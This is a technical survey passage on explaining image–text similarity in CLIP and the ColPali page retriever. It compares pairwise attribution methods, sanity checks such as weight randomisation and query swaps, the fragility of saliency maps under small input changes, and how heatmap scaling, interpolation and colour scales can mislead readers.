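*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) brought pairwise explanations to image search, using a version of the Shapley value extended to pairs. The Shapley value divides a score among features by averaging how much each one adds over all the orders in which the features could be added. The method can also explain a result relative to another result. For two similar pictures of guitar players, the ordinary map highlighted the guitar, but a map relative to the second-best result, which showed only a guitar, highlighted the player.

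Researchers can rarely check such explanations against a known answer. To create a case where they could, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, trained a text model to predict how many nouns two sentences share, so the pairs that should matter are the matching nouns. Multiplying the token embeddings, the text version of a similarity map, also highlighted identical words that weren't nouns. Its average agreement with the correct pairs was 0.67, compared with 0.81 for BiLRP, a method that traces relevance back through both encoders.

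*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applied the four-score calculation directly to CLIP. For each patch–token pair, it repeated the calculation while hiding random selections of the other patches and tokens, then averaged the results. With 49 patches and 128 random selections, one image–text pair took 70 seconds on a laptop. The number of model evaluations grows with the number of patches times the number of tokens, so larger grids quickly become slow to compute.

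### FIxLIP: fitting a simple model to masked inputs

FIxLIP, the method in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimates all the pairs together. It hides random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's similarity for each masked input, and fits a simple formula to the results. If $M$ is the set of patches and tokens left visible, the formula predicts the similarity as

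$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

where $e_0$ is a constant, $e_i$ is what patch or token $i$ adds by itself, and $e_{ij}$ is what the pair adds when both are visible. The pairs include two words or two patches as well as a word and a patch. FIxLIP never hides the start, end and padding tokens, so it assigns them no value.

The fit minimises a quantity called p-faithfulness. It is the average squared gap between the real similarity $\nu(M)$ and the predicted one, taken over random masks in which each of the $n$ patches and tokens stays visible with probability $p$:

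$$\mathfrak{F}_p = \sum_{M} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\bigl(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\bigr)^2$$

Here $|M|$ is the number of visible patches and tokens. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

With $p = 0.5$, every mask has the same weight. The method uses a higher $p$ to give more weight to nearly complete inputs, which limits the problem of unfamiliar, mostly blank images. For example, with two tokens and $p = 0.7$, the intact input has a weight of 0.49 and the empty one 0.09. But if $p$ is too high, too few masks hide both members of a pair, and the fit needs such masks to estimate the pair's interaction. They make up 9% of masks at $p = 0.7$ and only 0.25% at $p = 0.95$.

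FIxLIP takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. CLIP's ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 196 patches, which together with a 30-token caption form 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP can restrict itself to the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a token, or first choose 72 promising patches and tokens and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them.

CLIP's separate encoders reduce the computation needed for masking, because the software can encode masked images and masked captions separately, then compare every image with every caption. For example, 1,448 of each would give about 2.1 million similarities, the number FIxLIP used per explanation in the main experiments. This reduced the model's running time by a factor of more than 20, but the whole procedure became only about five times faster.

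### Results on MS COCO and ImageNet

The MS COCO experiments used 1,000 image–caption pairs with especially high CLIP similarity scores. On new masks, the similarities predicted by the competing methods had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with CLIP's actual ones. FIxLIP did better, partly because it is fitted to masked inputs of the same kind. It also did better on a less circular test, finding which patches and words to delete or insert, although its accuracy fell on the model with smaller patches.

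The ImageNet experiments placed four labelled photographs in a grid and paired them with a text naming one to four of the objects. The measure is the share of the explanation's total weight that has the right sign: positive between a word and its own photograph, negative between a word and the others. Random guessing scores 0.25. These are the results for CLIP's ViT-B/32:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
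|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one value per patch) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (one per patch or token) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Moeller's gradient method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The four-object column exaggerates the advantage of pairs. A method with one value per patch has to use the same map for all four words, so only about a quarter of its weight can fall on the object that each word names. In the one-object column, which is a fairer comparison, the gap between FIxLIP and Grad-ECLIP is 0.13.

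Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, found a way to do well on this test with less computation. They recomputed an existing map with different words of the text hidden, then used Shapley values to work out how much each word changed each patch's value. One of the maps they started with was MaskCLIP, a similarity map that uses patch vectors from CLIP's last attention layer. On ViT-B/16 with one object, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.86, compared with 0.76 for FIxLIP.

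For a one-word text, this calculation subtracts the map for no text from the map for the word. Much of what is wrong with a CLIP similarity map therefore seems to be a pattern shared by the maps for all texts. But the new values at each patch add up to the old map's value minus its value for no text, not to CLIP's score. If the old map omitted something that affected CLIP's score, the new one cannot recover it.

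Scoring word and patch pairs can reveal mistakes that a single map would hide. In one photograph of parking meters, FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". CLIP's high similarity score for the caption came partly from this mistaken match.

### The gradient method of Moeller and colleagues

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the same four-score subtraction, but apply it to the whole image $a$ and the whole caption $b$:

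$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Here $f$ is the similarity, $r_a$ is a black image and $r_b$ is a text made only of padding tokens. Calculus then divides this total among the pairs. The software moves from the black image to the real one in 50 small steps. At each step it computes the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how much every output number changes when each input number changes slightly. It averages these tables, does the same for the text, and combines the two:

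$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\right) (b-r_b)_j$$

$J^a$ and $J^b$ are the averaged Jacobians, and $k$ runs over the dimensions of the shared embedding. The contribution of a patch-token pair is the sum of the entries that belong to that patch and token.

Apart from a small numerical error, the contributions add up to the four-score total. They add up to the similarity itself only if the black image and the padding text have a similarity of about zero with everything. That is doubtful for CLIP, whose vectors lie in narrow cones. The omitted term $f(a, r_b)$, the image's similarity to the padding text, may also differ between images and could then affect which one ranks first.

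#### A direct test of the similarity map

Moeller and colleagues compared their method with the plain product of token and patch embeddings, and they included a random order in their deletion and insertion tests. These are the results for OpenAI's original CLIP on MS COCO:

| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Peak inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
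| Similarity of final token and patch vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 21.4% |
| The same, with vectors from an earlier layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 38.1% |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | – |
| Gradient method | 16.33 | 24.43 | 79.0% |

The plain similarity map did worse than chance in both directions. Its brightest patches affected CLIP's output less than patches picked at random, which fits the finding that CLIP's maps tend to be brighter on the background. This result is the strongest evidence that such maps are unfaithful to CLIP as well as implausible. It is weak evidence about ColPali, because ColPali's training acted on the similarities themselves.

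#### What CLIP matches, and where it fails

The method's results suggest that CLIP matches words to objects, even though it was trained only to compare whole captions with whole images. In photographs with two different objects, a word and its own object contributed positively to the score in 97.1% of cases. The contribution was negative in 65.6% of cases when the word was paired with the other object, so mismatches often lower the score. When Moeller and colleagues replaced an object in 100 captions with a plausible wrong one, the contribution of that word and region fell in 95.2% of cases.

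This ability varies greatly between objects and between models. In a version of OpenCLIP, 92% of the positive contribution for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box on average, but only 7% did for "snowboard". Brief standard training on matching MS COCO images to captions, without boxes, raised the share of peaks inside the box from 63.3% to 83.2%. About half of the worst failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects nearly always appear together. If CLIP matches "snowboard" with snow, a map that highlights the snow accurately shows the model's mistake.

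The main weakness of these results is that a patch's score can reflect other parts of the image. To save computation, Moeller and colleagues attribute the similarity to vectors from the second-to-last layer, where self-attention has already mixed information between patches. They acknowledge that these vectors aren't strictly tied to their positions, so a contribution from the sheep's position isn't exactly a contribution from the sheep's pixels.

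Other researchers have begun to use the method for purposes where this matters less. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses it to predict where people look, so the map must match their gaze but need not explain CLIP.

### Splitting the image vector into its parts

An older approach avoids both masking and derivatives. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that every layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total. CLIP's image vector is therefore a sum of what each layer wrote into the class token. Each attention layer's part is in turn a sum over heads and patches. The direct contribution of patch $i$ is

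$$c_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where $z_i^{l-1}$ is the patch's vector just before layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention that head $h$ of the class token pays to it, $W^{l,h}$ is that head's learned matrix, and $P$ is CLIP's final matrix. The dot product of $c_i$ with a text vector gives the patch's value in the heatmap.

This map uses the vectors that the class token received from the patches, whereas an ordinary CLIP similarity map is built from patch vectors that the model itself never uses. After Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all classes, this map's average IoU was 54.5 on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, compared with 44.5 for Grad-CAM.

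They also found that some heads specialise, for instance in colours, counting or locations. In a test where CLIP tends to use the background to judge whether a bird is a waterbird, they replaced the contributions of the location heads with their averages. ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-affected group of photographs rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% at best when they removed random heads. This is good evidence that the location heads influence the output, although a larger model improved only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

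Direct contributions leave out the effects a layer has through later layers. If an early layer copies information about the word on a sign into a neighbouring patch, and the class token later takes it from there, the decomposition attributes the contribution to the neighbouring patch. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with averages and lost little accuracy, but the last four layers still depend on what the earlier ones computed. The method also uses one vector for the whole text, so it gives a value for each patch rather than for each word and patch pair.

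*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the idea to vision transformers with other forms of attention. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends it to CLIP's convolutional encoders, dividing the image vector among combinations of neurons and attention heads.

### How the methods compare

Unlike CLIP Surgery, the methods below do not change the network. They differ in what they do to the input and in what their values add up to.

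| Method, applied to CLIP | Cost for one image and text | What stays fixed | What the values add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity map | One run of each encoder | Everything | Nothing in the score |
| FIxLIP | Thousands of runs | The model, but not the input | Approximately, the score of each masked input |
| Moeller and colleagues | 50 steps per encoder, with derivatives | The model and the layers before the chosen one | The score minus two reference scores, plus a third |
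| Gandelsman and colleagues | One run, storing intermediate results | Attention weights and scaling, as computed for the intact image | The attention layers' direct share of the score |

FIxLIP measures what happens when part of the image or text is missing, so it is the most useful method for predicting that. The gradient method scores better at linking words to objects, but some of the vectors along its path lie between those of a black image and a photograph, and possibly no real image produces them. The decomposition takes little enough computation to run on a whole collection, but it can't separate the contributions of individual words in a query.

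### Why nobody has done this for page retrieval

No one appears to have applied these methods to a late-interaction page retriever. Georgiou uses plain patch similarities to select regions. Qiao and colleagues come closest to dividing the score when they separate the query's words from its special tokens, but they don't divide it among places on the page.

One obstacle is the number of pairs. ColPali's 1,024 patches and a 15-token query form 539,241 pairs, 97% of which are pairs of patches, and a standard least-squares fit would need a table of over two terabytes. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) reports poor fits on two samples with far fewer pairs. It used FIxLIP on a medical version of CLIP, with long captions, just over 70 patches and tokens, and 50,000 masks. For both samples, a measure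 of fit quality that penalises extra terms was negative. Grouping related words, so that "saddle embolus" counted as one unit instead of four fragments, reduced the number of units to fewer than 15 and made the fit stable.

MaxSim removes part of the difficulty because its score is already a sum over query tokens, so a single run on a masked page gives the new maximum for every token. To explain the score for a fixed query, a tester can leave the words unmasked and fit a separate formula, with 1,024 single terms, to each token's maximum. The resulting values would apply to query tokens in context, because the language model has already mixed information across the query's words.

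But redundant matches, which weaken deletion tests, are also a problem for this fit. If five patches match "revenue" equally well, the maximum falls only when a mask hides all five. At $p = 0.7$ that happens in about one in 400 masks, so the fit would give each patch almost no value. Pairwise terms wouldn't fully solve this, since they can't express that any one of the five patches is enough to keep the maximum unchanged.

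Grouping the patches would reduce both the number of pairs and the redundancy among patches. The paragraphs and tables that Georgiou's OCR system finds are natural groups. Thirty regions and ten words form 780 pairs, fewer than FIxLIP handles on a small CLIP model. Hiding a whole table would remove most of the patches that can stand in for one another, though not a copy of the same figure in another region.

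The gradient method could show where on the page a winning patch's content came from, a narrower question that matters more for heatmaps. The tester would keep the query token's embedding fixed and trace its similarity to that one patch back to the pixels. With 50 steps, this takes 50 backward passes per query token, or 750 for a 15-token query. The steps between a blank white page and the real one are pages with faint print, which are probably less unusual as inputs than half-black photographs. If a blank margin won the match for "revenue" and the trace led to the figures in a table, masking that table would show whether the trace was right.

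## Randomising the model, swapping the query, shifting the page

Deletion tests and fitted explanations take dozens or thousands of model runs per page, but some bad maps fail checks that need far fewer. A map that explains why a model matched a page to a query should change when the model, the query or the page's content changes, but stay much the same when the page shifts by a few pixels.

### Replacing the trained weights

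*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. The paper therefore proposed a test that doesn't rely on appearance. The tester draws a map for the trained model, replaces the trained weights with random ones, draws the map again and measures how similar the two maps are. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

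Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers, both cumulatively from the output layer to the input and one layer at a time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were random. It also did badly in a second test, which compared a normal model with one trained on shuffled labels.

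For Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues took into account which values in the maps were positive and which were negative. When they ignored the signs, the maps before and after randomisation still ranked the pixels similarly, and the bird in their example stayed recognisable. But the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

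The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld point out that a handwritten digit on an empty background is the only thing to highlight. Even an untrained network may respond to it, so a good method could produce the same map for trained and untrained networks. They built a harder task by placing two photographs in each image, with only one determining the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one, such as an espresso, for the trained network. It therefore passed the test, but Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

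Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noisy maps can also do well on randomisation tests. Two maps of unrelated noise get almost the lowest possible score on a common similarity measure, so a noisy method appears very sensitive to the model. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation test.

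They also showed that randomising a layer may leave the model largely unchanged, because many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unaltered. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, and the map stayed nearly the same, as a faithful map should. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

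The test still catches failures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (January 2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests a vision transformer but keeps its trained query, key and value matrices, so the model isn't fully random even at the last stage. Results also depend on the similarity measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Pearson correlation showed more similarity between the maps than rank correlation did.

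All three papers test image classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a randomisation test of similarity maps from CLIP or ColPali.

For ColPali, randomising only the final matrix would be a poor test. Tokens and patches share this matrix, and a random matrix with 128 outputs roughly preserves the angles between the vectors it receives, with a typical error of about 0.1 in cosine similarity. The map could therefore keep much of its shape, because the trained layers below largely determine those angles. A better test would randomise the language model and then the image encoder as well. It would also compare the resulting maps with a map of ink density, since even an untrained network gives print and blank paper different vectors, and its map might still trace the text.

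### Swapping the query and the page

Users of a retriever can change the query instead of the weights, which doesn't require encoding the page again. For the query "What was the Q3 revenue?", they would compare the map for "revenue" with the maps for an unrelated word, such as "giraffe", and a stop word, such as "the". A near-synonym such as "income" wouldn't work as the unrelated word, because a good retriever should treat it much like "revenue".

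The stop word needs to be a separate query because the language model can mix the meaning of "revenue" into "the" when both appear in the real query. This mixing may be why "does" and "services" shared a best match in Qiao and colleagues' example.

Raw attention and attention rollout fail the query-swap check by design. Neither uses the text, as *Grad-ECLIP* notes, so each produces the same map for an image whatever the query. CLIP's similarity maps would probably do badly too, because the map for an empty string looks much like the map for a real label.

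On a document, a high correlation between two maps can be harmless. In this invented example, both maps peak in the right place:

| Patch | "revenue" | "staffing" |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue figure | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Staffing figure | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Other print | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Each of five blank patches | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The correlation between the two maps is 0.84 over all eight patches, but only because both maps are dark on the blank patches. Over the three printed patches it is −0.50. The tester should therefore calculate the correlation over printed patches only, and separately count how often the maps for different queries peak on the same blank patch.

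To see what correlation would be alarming, suppose each map is the sum of a pattern $c$ that all queries share and a part $d$ that is specific to the query. If these parts are uncorrelated and the specific parts of the two maps vary equally, the correlation between the maps is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

A correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation between patches does not depend on the query. There is no standard threshold, but 0.8 over printed patches seems alarming, and anything above 0.5 means that the pattern shared across queries accounts for more of the variation than the pattern specific to each query.

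Testing one unrelated word isn't enough, because a region can look specific to the query on average and still respond more strongly to something else. *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) tests this for CLIP by masking the region that matters most to the target label and finding which other label's score falls furthest. Masking might lower the score for "dog" by 3 points and the scores for other labels by 1 point on average, which makes the region seem specific to the dog. But if the score for "grass" falls by 5, the region matters more to "grass" than to "dog". Someone testing heatmaps could use ten unrelated words and report the highest correlation as well as the average.

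For ColPali, a high correlation would mean that the retriever gives high similarities to mostly the same patches whatever the query, so the map can't explain why this particular query returned the page. High-norm background patches could cause this.

Swapping the page can reveal other problems. If "revenue" reaches a similarity of 0.62 on the correct page and at least 0.60 on half of 20 irrelevant pages, the bright spot on the correct page is weak evidence of why that page ranked first. The tester can also compare where the bright patches appear on pages with different layouts. A pattern that stays in the same place, like ColPali's O-shaped region, comes from the model rather than the page.

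### Maps that move while the output stays the same

The best-known work on unstable saliency maps concerns image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The predicted label stayed the same, but the saliency map could shift to something irrelevant, in one case from a truck to the cloud above it. Even with random noise, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps changed little.

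Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* and made the maps match pictures they chose. A photograph of a dog produced the saliency map of a cat while the classifier's output stayed almost constant.

They attribute this to the network's geometry. The gradient is at right angles to the surface on which the output is constant. Where that surface bends sharply, a small step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient. Smoothing the bends when computing the map largely restored the original map.

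That explanation doesn't apply to similarity maps, which use no gradients, but they can still be manipulated. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), Babadi and Karimipour altered photographs to shift CLIP's similarity maps towards irrelevant regions while preserving the predicted label. Across three versions of CLIP and three collections of photographs, the IoU between the brightest patches before and after the alteration ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, so some maps changed a great deal and others only a little.

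Babadi and Karimipour also report that no label's probability changed by more than 0.004, but this does not establish that the predicted labels stayed the same. In their comparison with ordinary attacks, the predicted label changed in examples where the probability shifted by 0.0014 to 0.0061. Better evidence comes from the two examples in that comparison where they say the label did not change, which had IoUs of 0.23 and 0.50.

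The experiment on the method's components is harder to interpret because the map changed most in the version that only tried to preserve the prediction, and the text doesn't match the table. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would show how much of the change required a deliberate attack.

The basic result is still plausible, because the final patch vectors can change without affecting CLIP's score.

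In ColPali, MaxSim scores each token by the similarity of its best-matching patch, regardless of where that patch is on the page. If an alteration lowered the best patch from 0.70 to 0.50 and raised a distant one from 0.50 to 0.70, the score would stay the same. It is unknown whether anyone can make such a change to a real page without visible traces.

### Harmless changes to try on a document

Ordinary users have more to fear from scanners and page layouts than from attackers. These changes should leave a good map largely intact:

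| Change | How to make it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by half a patch | Move the resized page 7 pixels for ColPali | Shift the map back before comparing |
| New margin | Add a white border | The print shrinks when the model resizes the page |
| Another font | Re-export the document with the same line breaks | Words change width and cross different patch borders |
| Another resolution | Scan or export at a different setting | Some retrievers, such as ColQwen2, change the number of patches |
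| Paraphrased query | Reword the question around the key term | Compare the maps for the word that both versions share |

The half-patch shift changes which pixels share a patch. The borders between ColPali's 14-pixel patches fall at 84, 98, 112 and so on. If "Q3" occupies pixels 85 to 96, it fits inside one patch. After a shift of 7 pixels to the right, it occupies pixels 92 to 103, and the border at 98 puts "Q" in one patch and "3" in the next.

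Suppose the patch containing "Q3" has a similarity of 0.70 to the query token, and a heading with "Q2" in larger print has 0.58. If shifting the page splits "Q3" across two patches with similarities of 0.55 and 0.50, and the heading stays at 0.58, the peak moves to the wrong quarter. *ColMate* identifies such split words as a problem for MaxSim in training.

Experiments on image encoders support this explanation. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well simple probes could read coloured grids from an encoder's output, with images fixed at 512 × 512 pixels and patches at 16 × 16. Accuracy generally fell as the cells became smaller, but neighbouring grid sizes could give quite different results, depending on how the cells lined up with the patch borders.

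In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran encoders four times per image, once normally and then with the grid shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. Ercan then realigned the outputs and averaged them. This improved every main result, usually by about one percentage point for labelling regions of a photograph. One encoder's accuracy at matching points between photographs rose from 24.4% to 28.2%. The gains are modest, but the effect on documents may be larger because print has far more fine edges than most photographs.

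Averaging four maps would probably make a heatmap more stable too. But the score would still come from a single grid, so the heatmap would reflect it less faithfully unless the search engine averaged its similarities in the same way.

A shift of exactly one patch, 14 pixels, is a good control because it moves the whole page but divides each word among patches in the same way. If the map still highlights the same words after this shift but not after the half-patch shift, the patch grid is the likely cause of the change.

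Paraphrases can also move the peak. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, had CLIP choose among boxes around people in 263 photographs. The texts "a person" and "a human" have a similarity of 0.94, yet CLIP chose different boxes for them in 17% of the photographs. Averaging over several wordings didn't help, and often favoured boxes containing background or only part of an object. CLIP encoded each box as a separate picture, so this isn't a test of patch maps. In both cases, though, a tiny difference in scores can change which box or patch scores highest.

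The query swap provides a scale for judging all these changes. Suppose the maps before and after a shift have a correlation of 0.85. If the maps for unrelated words also have a correlation of 0.85, the shift altered the map as much as switching to an unrelated word would. If the maps for unrelated words have a correlation of only 0.2, the map is fairly stable under the shift.

### Unstable map or unstable model

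A map that shifts after a harmless change may be a bad explanation, or it may accurately show that the model's response has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results the second way, holding that the maps correctly measured the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the network itself was fragile.

One test adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it, so the network computes the same thing as before. Dombrowski and colleagues note that some methods' maps change anyway, which must be due to the method rather than the model. Similarity maps always pass this test because the embeddings stay the same.

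For real changes to a page, the tester should record the page's score and its margin over the next page alongside each map. If both hold steady while the peak moves, the peak is an unstable explanation of a stable result. MaxSim makes this quite likely. If no similarity changes by more than $\varepsilon$, a token's highest similarity can't change by more than $\varepsilon$ either, but its location can jump to any patch that was within $2\varepsilon$ of the maximum. In the earlier two-page example, patches 1 and 2 had similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 to "revenue". Lowering the first and raising the second by just over 0.01 each would swap their order, with almost no effect on the score. Marking every patch close to the maximum would give a steadier picture than marking only the brightest.

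If the score or the ranking changes along with the map, the model itself is unstable, and a smoother map would hide the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that changing the scale or viewpoint of photographs made CLIP misclassify more of them, and that more of the errors came from relying on the background. A heatmap that moved to the background in those photographs could be accurately showing what CLIP relied on.

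The score can also fall while the map for every word stays the same. In ColPali, the change must then come from something those maps leave out, such as a padding token or one of the page's instruction embeddings.

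## How scaling, colour and selection create confidence

Even when a map's numbers are accurate and stable, the way software draws them can mislead. A ColPali heatmap depends on at least half a dozen drawing choices, which users can easily leave at their defaults. Several of these defaults make a weak map look as convincing as a strong one.

### Scaling each map to its own range

A colour scale assigns a colour to every number from 0 to 1, so the software first has to convert the similarities to that range. The usual method is min-max scaling, which turns a patch's similarity $s$ into

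$$\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest similarities on the same map. This invented example shows one query token's similarities on an irrelevant page and a relevant one:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant page, raw similarity | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Relevant page, raw similarity | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
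| Either page, scaled to its own range | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Irrelevant page, on a shared scale | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Relevant page, on a shared scale | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1 |

The two heatmaps are identical when each is scaled to its own range, even though the token adds 0.65 to the relevant page's score and only 0.14 to the irrelevant page's.

Min-max scaling produces identical heatmaps whenever one similarity map is a stretched or shifted copy of another. A constant added to every similarity cancels in the subtractions, and a positive number multiplying them all cancels in the division. The scaling therefore discards how high the similarities are and how much they vary, which a reader needs to tell a strong match from a weak one.

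Every map also gets at least one patch at full brightness, even if the similarities are random noise, unless all its values are equal. In the earlier two-page example, page A's similarities to "2019" were 0.30, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.29, which look dim on a shared scale. Scaled to their own range, they become 0.67, 0, 1 and 0.33, so patch 3 appears at full brightness although its similarity is only 0.03 above the lowest.

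One unusually high value makes the other patches look dimmer. If a blank patch has a similarity of 0.90, the patch with the printed word has 0.50 and the rest of the page has 0.10, the blank patch sets the top of the scale and the word appears at half brightness.

The remedy is to use the same minimum and maximum values for every map in a figure. The visualization code in the medical-imaging library hi-ml (*Source code for health_multimodal.common.visualization*) always uses a colour scale from −1 to 1 and puts a colour bar beside the image. On that scale, the irrelevant page in the table would look almost uniform, but the relevant page would use less than a quarter of the colours. A range of 0.1 to 0.7 for both pages would give more contrast and still keep them comparable.

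Even on a shared scale, a token that matches almost every page will look bright on irrelevant pages, so the figure also needs a control page or query.

### What the tools do by default

*Use Text To Retrieve Images* (Clay, 2024) reproduces ColPali's early plotting code, which scales each token's map separately and has a drawing function that rejects any value outside 0 to 1. Qdrant's tutorial also scales each map separately, as does the drawing function in Sentence Transformers unless the user supplies a range. A ColPali demo on Hugging Face scales each token's map, enlarges it and then scales it again.

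| Tool | Range of the colour scale | Enlargement | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColPali's early code, from Clay | Each map's own | Bicubic | Mako |
| Sentence Transformers | Each map's own, by default | Not stated | Mako |
| Qdrant | Each map's own | Linear | Jet |
| Demo on Hugging Face | Each map's own, applied twice | Bicubic | Viridis |
| hi-ml | Always −1 to 1 | Not stated | The user's choice |

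A colour bar helps readers only if it shows the raw similarities. ColPali's early code leaves the bar out by default. Clay switched it on, but the code had already converted the similarities to whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the bar shows those numbers.

The one-step heatmap function in Sentence Transformers has no setting for a shared range, so users who want one have to compute the similarities with one function and draw them with another. The documentation recommends a shared range for the maps of different tokens, which makes the words on one page comparable. To compare two pages, users have to pass the same range for both.

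The current sample code from Faysse and colleagues passes the similarity maps to the plotting function without specifying a range, so anyone who copies it gets the package's default.

Old defaults can also remain in copied code. The maintainers of the ViDoRe benchmark software deprecated its interpretability module in version 4.0.2, according to release notes on GitHub, but the Hugging Face demo still imports its scaling function from that module.

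The same problem occurs outside retrieval. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation for Zennit, a library for explaining neural networks, warns that a map's smallest value may be above 0 even when 0 is the smallest possible value. Min-max scaling would still give that value the colour for "nothing".

### Smooth enlargement

Enlarging the patch grid with linear interpolation fills the space between patch centres with gradually changing values. If neighbouring patches have similarities of 0.20 and 0.60, the point halfway between them gets 0.40. This gradual change can run across the middle of a word, and a reader may think the model distinguished between its letters.

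Bicubic enlargement fits a curve through several patches and can produce values higher than any of the originals. Take four patches in a row with similarities of 0.20, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20. The common form of the method gives the point between the two middle patches

$$\frac{-0.20 + 9(0.60) + 9(0.60) - 0.20}{16} = 0.65$$

so the peak lies on a patch border, above both of the patches that produced it. In the Hugging Face demo, the second round of scaling then makes this invented value the top of the colour scale.

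*TAB* (2024) describes a similar problem with attention maps for pairs of images. Earlier work used cubic enlargement, which smoothed the edges but also put peaks over patches whose attention was close to zero. *TAB* uses nearest-neighbour enlargement instead, which fills each patch with a single colour. Its code also stores the numbers in a different format from the older code, so the enlargement method may not explain the whole improvement.

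Enlargement can also move a peak. Qdrant's tutorial enlarges the grid with a SciPy function that by default places the centres of the outermost patches at the edge of the image, instead of half a patch further in. On ColPali's 448-pixel page, a peak in the first or last column therefore appears 6.5 pixels too close to the edge. That is about half a patch, which could be enough to move the peak off a short word. The error shrinks to almost nothing in the middle of the page.

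Nearest-neighbour enlargement with thin lines along the patch borders avoids all three problems. The result looks cruder, but it shows that the model's scores locate a match only to within a patch.

### Rainbow colours and transparency

Qdrant's tutorial uses the jet colour scale, which runs from dark blue through cyan, green, yellow and red to dark red. A smooth rise in similarity therefore looks like a series of coloured rings, with apparent edges where the data have none. A red centre inside a yellow ring suggests an object with an outline, but similarity may only rise gradually towards the centre.

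Jet's brightness is also misleading because it increases towards the middle of the scale and then decreases, so the highest and lowest values are both dark. In a black-and-white printout, the best match can look much like the background. Mako and viridis are better choices because they get steadily lighter from one end to the other.

An overlay's colours also depend on the page beneath it. Qdrant's code blends the heatmap and the page in equal parts. The top value in the jet colormap is dark red, which becomes dull pink over white paper and nearly black over black ink. Two patches with the same similarity can therefore look quite different, and a reader can't reliably match either to a colour bar.

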